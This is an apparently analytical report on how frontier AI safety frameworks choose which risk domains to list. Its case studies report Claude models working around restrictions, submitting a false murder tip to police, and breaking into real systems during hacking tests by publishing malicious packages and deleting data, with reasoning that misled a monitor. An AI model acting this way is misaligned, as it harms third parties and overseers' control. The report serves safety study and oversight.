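Once a domain is on the list, uncertainty leads developers to add protection. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for AI research, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder. It responded by publishing a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its users' or developers' work, which it had already promised to do for every later model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, according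 to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document that it wrote to meet legal requirements. But a developer that is unsure about an unlisted domain may leave it off the list, and it is hard to see why the same uncertainty should be treated differently.

Google has listed harmful manipulation as a risk domain, although it cannot yet measure this well. Google sets thresholds by starting from the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and working back to the smallest set of abilities that a model would need. A model reaches the manipulation threshold, added in 2025, if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, leading to severe harm. Google calls this level exploratory and the research behind it nascent. The threshold is vague, since testers could easily disagree about what counts as a substantial change in belief. But it gives Google's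 staff something to test against, and it comes with a recommended level of security.

### What a threshold triggers

Anthropic's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons show how much can depend on a listing. Its 2025 policy set the relevant threshold as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain such weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its next level of safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached this threshold. Its current policy has separate thresholds for known and novel weapons.

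Anthropic had published its plans for these safeguards in October 2024. A request to the model would meet several of them in turn:

- Access controls determine which protections apply to which customers. Most people get the standard ones. A partner with a legitimate need, such as a group doing safety tests, can ask for looser ones, and Anthropic then checks how trustworthy the partner is and how beneficial the work would be.
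- Classifier guards, which are separate models, read the request and the answer in real time. The guard on answers updates its score as the model produces each fragment of text, so it can step in before the answer is complete.
- Slower monitoring looks at conversations afterwards. A small, cheap model can scan everything and pass suspicious cases to a stronger one.
- A response team deals with jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. It retrains the classifiers on each new trick, or changes the model's instructions until a fix is ready.

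None of these would help if somebody stole the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because the thief could run the model without the classifiers and train away its refusals. The same plans therefore include measures to protect the weights. Employees get only temporary access to them, and more than one person has to authorize it. Anthropic also planned to set out fake weights as bait for intruders and to search its offices for listening devices.

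OpenAI sets two thresholds in each domain, High and Critical. A model that reaches High in biology or cybersecurity needs safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use it, along with tighter security. A model that reaches High in self-improvement needs only the tighter security. At Critical, the safeguards must be in place during development, and OpenAI promises to stop further development until it has specified them.

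Astra was the first model to reach Critical, in cybersecurity. OpenAI had said in the spring of 2025 that it did not yet have a model at this level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, and ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused work on Astra in the summer when it saw that the model might reach Critical, and that new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run it.

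The system depends on developers estimating a model's abilities correctly. OpenAI was not monitoring one of its models when it broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the company had underestimated what the model could do. Hacking was already on OpenAI's list of risks, so a longer list would not have helped.

OpenAI sometimes does more than its list requires. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, was the first model rated High in self-improvement to go on sale. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI increased its monitoring and checked the model's alignment, but doubts this would be enough if it mattered most.

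Google's Critical Capability Levels mark the point at which a model could contribute to severe harm. In April 2026, Google added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. One tracked level covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Another applies when a model understands its own situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out the model undermining human control.

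If a model reaches none of these levels, Google deems its risk acceptable for deployment under the framework, on the grounds that the model should lack the abilities needed to contribute much to a severe or significant harm. That follows only if the list includes every domain in which a model could contribute much to such harm. A model that was very good at something dangerous outside the listed domains would pass the assessment, and Google would have to catch the problem through its other safety practices.

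Both companies can also relax safeguards in response to competitors. Google may accept more risk from a model if similarly capable ones with weaker protections are already public, on the theory that one more adds little risk. OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, conclude that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and keep its own protections stronger than the competitor's.

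### Safeguards that apply whatever the list contains

Safeguards can cover harms that a framework doesn't list. OpenAI's framework covers only the most severe risks, and the company has other rules for the rest. For example, it bans the use of its products to manipulate political views, and it investigates influence operations. It also trains its models to refuse high-risk questions about building nuclear weapons and tests whether they refuse, even though nuclear weapons are no longer a Tracked Category.

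OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, gives an idea of how much testing happens outside the list. The part about the listed domains starts on page 71, after tests of how the model treats users under 18, how it handles conversations about mental health, how often it makes things up, and whether it obeys restrictions or deceives people about its work. Two outside groups, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, also tested its alignment, meaning whether it does what its developers and users intend.

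Some of OpenAI's newer safeguards depend on how people use a model, whatever the subject. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors most uses of its models, including all internal uses where a model can operate tools. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) also argues for written safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

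Anthropic and Google also have usage policies that ban fraud, malicious hacking and the sexual exploitation of children, among other things. Ordinary law provides some protection too. For example, American online services must report child sexual abuse material when they become aware of it, regardless of what any AI framework covers.

Unlisted areas usually lack a commitment made in advance. OpenAI's rules on political manipulation restrict what users may do, but they do not set a level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI must hold back a model. If a new model turned out to be far more persuasive than any before it, OpenAI might well delay the release, but its framework would not require a delay, whereas it would for biological weapons.

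An unlisted AI harm is therefore better covered than the untested chemicals on the first TSCA Inventory were. It is more like a substance that is registered under REACH but not on the Candidate List, which is subject to general duties but not the strongest ones.

### Why persuasion left one list and joined others

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, had four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and a single category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 2025 version kept cybersecurity, narrowed the weapons category to biology and chemistry, and split autonomy into three parts, of which only self-improvement is tracked. It dropped persuasion and did not make it a Research Category.

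OpenAI's reasons were that persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe risks and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, such as labels that show where an image came from. The company did not say which of the five criteria persuasion had failed. Measurability alone can hardly have been the problem, because OpenAI had tested for persuasion under the old framework and had rated GPT-4o "medium" in 2024. It seems more likely that persuasion failed on severity or on the requirement that harm be immediate or irreparable. A slow change in what millions of people believe would not easily meet that last requirement.

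Fortune (2025) reported that several experts praised the new version's clearer risk categories and its attention to threats such as models that replicate themselves or evade safeguards, while others were concerned. Under the old version, OpenAI had said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk.

Google, by contrast, added manipulation to its framework five months later, by which time the EU Code had also named it. OpenAI had signed the Code, even though its own framework leaves manipulation out. In May 2026, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to cover its obligations under the Code and SB 53. OpenAI (2026) said that the older framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

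The two documents therefore contain two lists and define severe harm differently. The older framework covers harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The newer one sets its threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The financial threshold in the company's own framework is at least a hundred times higher than in the one it wrote for regulators.

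OpenAI includes manipulation on its newer list but gives no capability tiers for it, whereas it describes three tiers, with examples, for cyberattack, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that monitoring for misuse after release may work better than testing beforehand. That argument is reasonable for influence operations, which consist of many ordinary-looking messages and are easier to detect from patterns across accounts than from any single answer. But the EU Code calls for measurable tiers for each risk it names. Evidently, a regulator can get a company to list a domain without getting it to analyze that domain as deeply as the others.

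Cyberattack is a similar case at Anthropic. Up to 2025, its policy described cyber operations as a capability that needed investigation, with testing but no fixed threshold. Its 2026 risk reports leave cyberattack out of their core threat models, yet it was the first domain in which OpenAI judged any model to be Critical. The two companies build similar products for similar customers, so their risks can't differ that much. They more likely disagree about what a list is for. Anthropic has other measures against hacking, starting with its usage policy, but its core threat models don't show how it judges that risk.

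Companies can also change these lists quickly. Anthropic has published eight versions of its policy since September 2023, and Google DeepMind has published four versions of Google's framework since May 2024. A developer could add a domain within weeks of discovering a danger, whereas the EU needs about five years to restrict a single PFAS. The developer could also remove a domain as quickly, without outside approval.

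### The EU Code's duty to look further

The EU Code tries to avoid the weakness of a fixed list. Every signatory has to assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber offense, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It must also search for others. The Code sets out the steps:

1. The company compiles a list of risks that could come from its model, under five broad headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole. It has to take account of research, incidents, near misses, and information from the EU's AI Office.
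2. It analyzes the nature and sources of each one.
3. It decides which of them are systemic, which in the AI Act means roughly that they arise from the most advanced capabilities and could have a large effect that spreads widely.

A risk judged systemic in this process goes through the same assessment as the four named risks. The Code suggests candidates, including concentration of power and risks to mental health, privacy, economic security and democratic processes.

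These criteria are looser than OpenAI's. Under the Code, the speed of a harm and the difficulty of reversing it help to show that a risk is systemic, but neither is required. A harm that built up over a decade could qualify, even if the company had no good test for it at the outset.

The search for other risks has so far added nothing to OpenAI's public list. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a broad process for identifying risks, then names the same four categories as the Code. OpenAI may have looked carefully and found no fifth risk that qualified. It still decides for itself what the search has found, although the AI Office can question the result. Google similarly commits in its framework to keep assessing whether severe risks could arise in other domains, and it has since added manipulation.

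### The case for a short list

Companies defend short lists mainly by arguing that each severe risk needs a lot of attention. OpenAI believes that only a limited number of AI capabilities could create new risks of severe harm, and it set a high bar for inclusion so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. OpenAI described this as a "sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most" in *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, its announcement of the framework's 2025 version.

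OpenAI's work on biology shows how much effort a single domain takes. Specialists wrote tests for five stages of making a biological weapon, from the initial idea to the weapon's release, and some of the tests cover troubleshooting laboratory work. To approximate what a determined attacker could get out of a model, OpenAI runs such tests on a version that rarely refuses and has the best tools available. It can follow up with expert interviews or laboratory experiments. Then it has to design safeguards and check that they work. If OpenAI had twenty domains instead of three, it would need many more specialists or much shallower tests.

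A company also has reason to be strict about which domains get a threshold that can stop development. The threshold must be clear enough that staff can tell when a model has crossed it, and well-founded enough that executives will accept the consequences of stopping. If the company attached one to every vague concern, it would constantly be halting work or finding excuses not to.

The companies can also point out that safeguards for a listed domain often help elsewhere. Google notes that protecting a model's weights is useful against both misuse and misalignment. Security that keeps bioterrorists from stealing the weights also keeps fraudsters from stealing them. Monitoring an AI agent for unauthorized actions can also work whatever the agent is doing. Other safeguards carry over poorly, and classifiers depend most on the list. A classifier trained to recognize questions about pathogens will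 let a fake invoice through because the invoice doesn't resemble anything it learned to detect.

### What critics object to

The most direct complaint is that the lists leave out important things. Mowshowitz, writing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI's 2025 changes downgraded and excluded key risk areas, and added that other companies do some of the same things.

A second complaint is that AI developers make these decisions themselves. A developer chooses its own criteria, decides which risks meet them, and judges whether its own model has crossed the threshold, whereas a chemical company may argue against putting its product on the Candidate List but has no vote. At OpenAI, an internal group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can reject those recommendations, and a board committee provides oversight. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety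 Framework v3.1*, a review of the latest version of Google's framework, welcomes the new lower tier of thresholds but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment and has limited external accountability.

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic changed its security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who tries to steal the model. Eight days later, it applied the revised standard to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic described the change as a minor revision, and it may have reflected a realistic view of what any company could defend against. Still, a company that can't fully meet its own standard can change it. Anthropic has since given its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

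The argument from depth is a good reason to keep the number of full thresholds small, but a much weaker reason to set no threshold at all for a risk that nobody can measure yet. Google's exploratory level for manipulation takes little work compared with a full program of tests. A developer could set similar provisional levels for other poorly understood risks, each with a date by which the developer must either improve the level or explain why it was dropped.

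## What harm has arisen outside the named domains?

Developers' lists can be checked against the failures that came to light in 2025 and 2026. In each of the five cases below, it matters whether the harm was on the developer's list, whether another safeguard applied, whether the list caused the harm or only failed to cover it, and what the developer did afterwards.

| Case | On the developer's list? | Other safeguards at the time | Role of the list | Added afterwards |
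|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers and companion chatbots (Character.AI) | It had no such list | Content filters, a separate model for teenagers | None | No open-ended chat for under-18s |
| Sexual images of real people (Grok) | No | A usage policy | Omission | Limits on editing photos of real people |
| False tip to police (Claude) | No | Instructions naming forbidden actions | Omission | No live web access in internal evaluations |
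| Break-ins during tests (Claude) | Partly | Ordinary safety training | May have contributed, through testing | Real-time blocking, stricter test environments |
| Biology classifiers not running (Claude) | Yes | Vendors' own vetting of contractors | None; a listed safeguard failed | Classifiers switched on |

### Companion chatbots and sexual images

Character.AI let people hold long conversations with invented characters, and many of its users were teenagers. In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued the company after her 14-year-old son died by suicide, alleging that he had become dependent on one of its chatbots. More families sued in 2025. In January 2026, the company and Google, a co-defendant, agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others, so no court ruled on whether the chatbots caused the deaths.

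Character.AI had no frontier safety framework, so a list of catastrophic risks can't have distracted it from other harms. It added a separate model for teenagers in December 2024 and barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025. California's governor signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, two weeks after signing SB 53, which contains a short list of catastrophic risks. Writing that list evidently did not stop the legislature from addressing a harm outside it.

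xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, did have a list. Its framework of August 2025 covers malicious use, mainly biological and chemical weapons and cyberattack, and loss of control. In late December 2025, people began asking Grok to undress women in photographs on the social network X, and Grok often complied. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated from a sample of Grok's images and estimated that it had produced about three million sexualized ones in eleven days. That is not a count of victims, since the estimate covers sexualized images whether or not the person shown had consented.

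xAI's usage policy already banned pornographic depictions of real people, but Grok had no technical block strong enough to enforce the ban. The company first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. In mid-January 2026 it said that it would stop Grok from editing photos to show real people in revealing clothing. If xAI could announce that within weeks, the earlier lack of a block was probably a matter of priorities more than of technical difficulty.

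It is hard to blame the framework for causing this harm, because many people already wanted sexual images of strangers and safeguards against nerve gas did not create that demand. Some users may have come to Grok because other companies' image tools refused their requests, but xAI's list did not cause those refusals. The harm came from an omission. xAI had also signed the safety chapter of the EU Code, which requires signatories to search for further risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Any search xAI made did not produce a working safeguard in time.

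### A false tip to the police

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, was inventing example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carrying them out. One page was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model used the site's form to say it might have information about a case. The model claimed to remember someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. The police later found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them.

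The model's instructions were a kind of list-based rule. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), they barred Claude from buying anything, opening or logging in to accounts, giving personal data and making any destructive submission. They did not bar it from submitting forms in general. A careful person would probably have seen a false murder tip as destructive, but the wording left that judgment to the model.

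Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later. The police called the delay unacceptable.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the case with others in which Claude submitted forms it should not have, ran commands on a server through a software flaw, accessed data that required a fee or an access token, or got around the limits of its own web tool. Anthropic judged all of these to have had minimal real-world impact. According to Fortune, the company describes most of them as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. The false tip does not fit that description well, because the instructions had not restricted forms.

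Anthropic's framework names loss of control over a model as a risk, but one false tip would never meet a threshold meant for catastrophes. Adding "lying to the police" to a list of severe risks would be silly. Anthropic instead took a more general approach. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company cut live web access for internal evaluations, which prevents this kind of accident on any website. Anthropic also said it was changing its training to make such behavior less likely.

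### Break-ins during security tests

Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems while taking tests of hacking ability. In each test, the model had to find secret information on a fictional target machine. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic reported the first three incidents in July 2026, after reviewing 141,006 test runs. It found the fourth in August, and a search of about 481 million transcripts then turned up no others as serious.

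The worst incident involved Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, the model needed a phone number to register an email address, and it tried to use payment credentials and find cryptocurrency to buy one. When that failed, it found a free disposable email service, opened an account on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and published three versions of a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security vendor's database.

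Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it was a permitted target because it happened to share a name with the fictional one. The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

The incidents fell somewhere between the domains of misuse and loss of control. Developers usually track hacking as a misuse risk, where a criminal asks a model for help and gets it, but here nobody had asked for an attack on a real company. The incidents did not clearly fit loss of control either, because Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt to hide anything.

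Anthropic blames the open connection and two faults in the models. One fault is recklessness, or a willingness to do harm to finish a task. The other is biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that its surroundings are real. Researchers tested this by rerunning Mythos 5 from points midway through the transcript, which they edited to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, relying on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now says it should not have made such strong claims on that basis.

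This is the only one of the five cases in which a list may have helped cause the harm. Many developers test models' hacking ability because they treat hacking as a severe risk, and they switch off a model's cyber safeguards to measure that ability fully. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that such tests are unusually likely to produce this behavior, because they reward persistence and creativity and evaluators run them many thousands of times. The classifier guards on Claude Fable 5, a publicly released model, would have blocked the three incidents that Anthropic examined in depth. Testing for a recognized danger therefore created a risk of harm that would have been lower in ordinary use.

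That still isn't displacement of the kind seen in the chemical cases, because the harm didn't arise from restricting anything. It is also unclear how much a formal list affected it. Anthropic runs these tests even though it leaves cyberattack out of its core threat models.

Anthropic has since built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a person. The company asks outside testers to verify that an environment is sealed and to state in the prompt what the model may and may not attack. It also tests new models on exercises that have no permitted solution. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models.

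These additions respond closely to incidents that had already occurred. Anthropic acknowledges that its earlier testing did not anticipate them and that other gaps probably remain. One of its new monitoring methods, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterward, would still have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

### A failure inside a listed domain

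Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons are among its most elaborate, but one part of them, its blocking classifiers, did not run for eleven months on the platforms where contractors rate and converse with its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company disclosed this in August 2026. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

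The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use. It disabled both the blocking and the logging, so finding a dangerous conversation later would have required going back to the raw transcripts. Anthropic had left the vetting of contractors to outside vendors, many of which had no screening that would have stopped even a less sophisticated attacker.

Anthropic then had another Claude model read every message people sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the remaining 440 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get dangerous answers. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

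This is reassuring, but the choice of which transcripts to read is a weak point. Anthropic says that an attacker could probably have got hired at a vendor, and that a red-teaming job would have been enough. That job would have given the attacker a good excuse for asking about pathogens, and staff apparently read only about one in ten of the flagged red-teaming transcripts.

A longer list of domains would not have prevented this failure. The domain already had a threshold, trained classifiers and specialist staff, but the safeguard failed because no one had checked whether it was running everywhere. The equivalent in chemical regulation is a banned substance that stays on sale because no one inspects the shops. Anthropic's first risk report, published in February 2026 while the safeguard was still missing from the contractor platforms, did not cover them.

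Listing may still have helped after the discovery. Anthropic could search the old conversations because it already knew which content to look for, and it had a regular place to disclose what it found because its framework requires risk reports. It had no established place to disclose the Philadelphia tip, which it disclosed as part of a newer effort to publish separate reports on model behavior.

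### Do lists draw effort away from other risks?

A list could also cause harm indirectly. If safety staff are scarce and their managers care most about the listed domains, the staff may neglect everything else. Developers can't easily dismiss this worry, because they defend short lists by arguing that each severe risk needs a great deal of attention.

Some frameworks seem to treat their list of risks as complete. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers on what their frameworks commit them to do. One framework scored zero on justifying its exclusions, which included persuasion and automated AI research, and zero on open-ended red-teaming, in which staff or outsiders look for dangers that nobody has named. The company may do more in practice than its framework promises, but the framework included no procedure for finding risks missing from its list.

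There is much less evidence about where people spend their time. Anthropic's security drive is a rare example. In April 2026, the company prioritized hardening its defenses over other work and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It says this work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties, where the break-ins happened.

Anthropic's concentrated effort on security left a serious gap, but the gap was in security itself. The extra people came from product development, and some researchers came from model training. Anthropic doesn't describe taking anyone away from work on fraud or child safety. A company worried enough about one risk can enlarge its total safety effort, so work on other risks need not shrink.

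Counting evaluations by category is another way to test the claim. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) sorted 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, by the abilities and tendencies named in the EU Code. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to do the sorting, after its labels had agreed well with human experts' labels on a sample of 597. One question could count in several categories.

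| What the question tests | Questions |
|---|---|
| Making things up | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 |
| Offensive hacking | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 17 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

Fewer than one question in ten thousand concerns weapons of mass destruction, while bias and made-up facts, which the frameworks mostly leave out, have tens of thousands each. One would expect the listed domains to dominate if lists pulled evaluation towards them.

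But this is weak evidence against the claim. Five of the six benchmarks came out before September 2023, when Anthropic published its first policy, so the frameworks could not have influenced them. The six also leave out the tests developers run specifically for listed domains. Prandi and colleagues did not include SecureBio's biosecurity tests in the count, although they found that OpenAI and Anthropic both used them.

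Some of the labels are also doubtful. Most of the questions labelled as tests of making things up come from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, where a model that doesn't know the answer counts as having invented one. Another of the six, Humanity's Last Exam, consists of 2,500 very hard questions written by experts. Gemini labelled 1,852 of them as tests of whether a model would use its abilities harmfully, and the same number as tests of making things up. It seems unlikely that three-quarters of a difficult exam is about harmful use.

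Even if every item were labelled perfectly, such a count would not measure effort. A laboratory study of whether a model helps novices handle viruses may take months and a great deal of money, but it would count as a single item, if at all. To find out whether lists draw effort away from unlisted risks, a researcher would need a developer's staffing or spending on each kind of risk before and after it adopted a list. Developers don't normally publish those figures.

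Developers can also overlook harms when they aren't working from a list of named risks. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) collected the risks that developers describe in 2,672 model cards, the documents that accompany released models. About 37 percent of the risks concerned system safety, failures and limitations, and nearly all of those were about models that lacked ability or robustness because of bugs, inefficiency or poor output. Few of these developers can have had a frontier safety framework, since few companies have published one. They probably wrote about technical faults because engineers notice those.

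### Why incident counts do not settle the matter

Public databases of AI incidents record harm instead of effort, so they may better show what lists do. A researcher could count the incidents inside and outside the listed domains and see which are growing, but would first have to decide what counts as one incident. The break-ins by Claude models involved seven test runs, which Anthropic groups into four incidents. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in the organization's incident monitor, combines the first three.

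The break-ins are also hard to categorize. The OECD entry's AI-generated summary attributes them to misconfigured test environments, which is close to Anthropic's first explanation but leaves out the recklessness that Anthropic stressed in September. A cataloguer might file the same events under security, malfunction or loss of control, depending on which account they had read. The AI Incident Database also uses software to sort some entries into seven broad risk domains devised at MIT. One entry from May 2026, about a law firm's alleged use of Claude in court cases, falls under false or misleading information, although the database also lists harm to the integrity of the courts.

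Even if all of that went perfectly, the counts could still mislead. Suppose that in one year there are 10 incidents in listed domains and 100 outside them, and that the use of AI triples over the next few years. Without safeguards, there would now be 30 listed incidents and 300 unlisted ones, but developers' safeguards prevent 28 of the 30. The number of unlisted incidents has tripled, and their share of all incidents has risen from 91 to 99 percent. The safeguards have displaced no harm into the unlisted areas, but a reader might well conclude from these figures that they had.

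Reporting also distorts the figures. Victims of fake sexual images can often see what was done to them, and journalists can check it, but a failed attempt to get help with a pathogen leaves no victim, and the developer may keep it confidential. A database will therefore tend to contain many unlisted harms and few listed ones, whether or not the lists prevent harm. The Philadelphia tip became public only because Anthropic searched its own records and published what it found. A company that didn't search would have fewer incidents on record.

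To show that a list caused harm, a study would have to compare what happened with what would have happened without the list, as ECHA's study of Swedish chemical volumes did. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its main list in April 2025 and Google added manipulation to its own five months later, which may allow such a comparison. If adding a domain draws effort away from others, Google's record on unlisted harms such as fraud should have worsened relative to OpenAI's after these changes, adjusting for how much people used each company's models. The test would be rough because the companies sell different products and both changed much else in the same period.

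## Do blocked users turn to other domains or other models?

A safeguard can displace misuse only if it stops somebody who then does something else. When an AI model refuses to help with a harmful plan, the person has four main options:

- give up;
- use the same model for a different kind of harm, for example by asking for scam messages after failing to get help with malware;
- take the same plan to a model with weaker safeguards, such as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run with no developer watching;
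- carry on without AI.

Misuse moves from one category on a developer's list to another only when a blocked user turns to a different harm. Switching models most closely resembles replacing bisphenol A with bisphenol S, because a near-equivalent does the same job outside the rule. Some people also try the same model again after it refuses. If they succeed, the block has failed rather than displaced the misuse.

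### Which switch is easiest?

In the chemical cases, a switch to a harmful substitute was likely when demand continued, the substitute worked in existing equipment, it had been tested less thoroughly than the original, and the property that made it useful also made it harmful. When people give up after a refusal, demand does not continue, so the first condition is not met. The other three options compare as follows.

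| Condition | Different harm, same model | Same harm, another model | Same harm, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand lasts | Only if the motive is a general one, such as money | Yes | Yes |
| The substitute fits | Rarely | Usually | Only with enough skill or staff |
| Less testing | Yes, if the harm is unlisted | Often | No developer is watching |
| Usefulness and harm go together | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes, but the work is slower |

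Someone who wants to spread a disease gains nothing from a fake invoice, so blocking help with biology should lead few users to turn to fraud. Someone who wants money has more alternatives. An extortionist may not care whether the money comes from stolen data or a romance scam, but switching to romance scams would require different contacts, software and victims.

Changing models takes much less effort, since the same request often works in the same software. Usefulness and harm also go together almost by definition, because a model that cannot give the dangerous answer is useless to the attacker. The relative harm, *r*, therefore depends mostly on how capable the other model is. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that, according to researchers, China's open-weight models are helping it close the capability gap with the United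 States, which would mean that *r* is rising.

For most substitutes *r* is probably below 1, but stealing a model's weights is one worrying exception. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic expects such theft to become more attractive as other ways of getting at the model's abilities close. A successful thief could do more harm with the stolen model than the original block prevented.

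### What developers' investigations show

None of the 2026 threat-intelligence reports discussed here tracks a group of users after they were blocked. The reports describe what accounts did before a ban, and a few operators who reappeared.

The largest data set does not follow users after they are banned. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share of accounts it scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of that period to 56 percent in the second. Attackers may have been getting more help from AI, or Anthropic may have become better at detecting them. Because the data cover only hacking with Anthropic's models, they cannot show whether anyone moved to fraud or to another company's models.

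Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) comes closest to showing what a user does after being blocked. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. The applicants wanted to find mutations that would help the virus spread and escape the immune system, and planned to do the work at a military institute. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. The platform's developer had already arranged for a competitor's model to receive requests that Claude would refuse.

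Anthropic banned the accounts and told the other AI companies affected. The operator regained access within days, then changed the platform so that biology requests went to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change, which the developer had described as a fix for excessive refusals. For this platform, the displaced share, *d*, was probably close to 1 for the requests Claude would have refused. Nobody has published what the other models answered, so *r* is unknown.

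Another case suggests a low *r*. A researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are in Anthropic's weakest class of models. Anthropic says its classifiers had confined the work to these models, and judged that the models gave mostly clerical help. If that is right, the classifiers moved the work to weaker models but still prevented most of the help AI could have given. However, Anthropic was assessing its own safeguards, and it is unclear whether the researcher had tried the stronger models first.

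In October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) concludes that the campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

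The campaign may still have used AI. One account that posted its cartoons labeled most of them as AI-generated, and the same user described wider operations that ran the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek and Qwen locally. The campaign achieved little. The YouTube videos that OpenAI found had single-digit view counts, and most of the posts on X got no response. It is unclear whether ChatGPT's help would have made the campaign more effective.

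No case in these reports clearly shows a person who was blocked in one domain and then turned to another. Some operators instead asked for something milder in the same domain. For example, a Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. When Claude refused, the propagandist used claims from anonymous sources instead.

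### Which models offenders use

The available evidence suggests that safeguards are not driving most offenders from guarded models to open-weight ones. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarizes a WIRED article, describes four groups that left their AI infrastructure exposed on the web. This let researchers at the security company CrowdStrike see which models the groups had used between May and August 2026. The groups had largely used versions of Claude, along with some open-weight DeepSeek models.

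OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two sets of accounts, probably run from China, that used ChatGPT even though Chinese models were freely available. OpenAI says it cannot tell why. Google found that Xanthorox, a criminal service advertised as an independent AI model, relied on commercial models.

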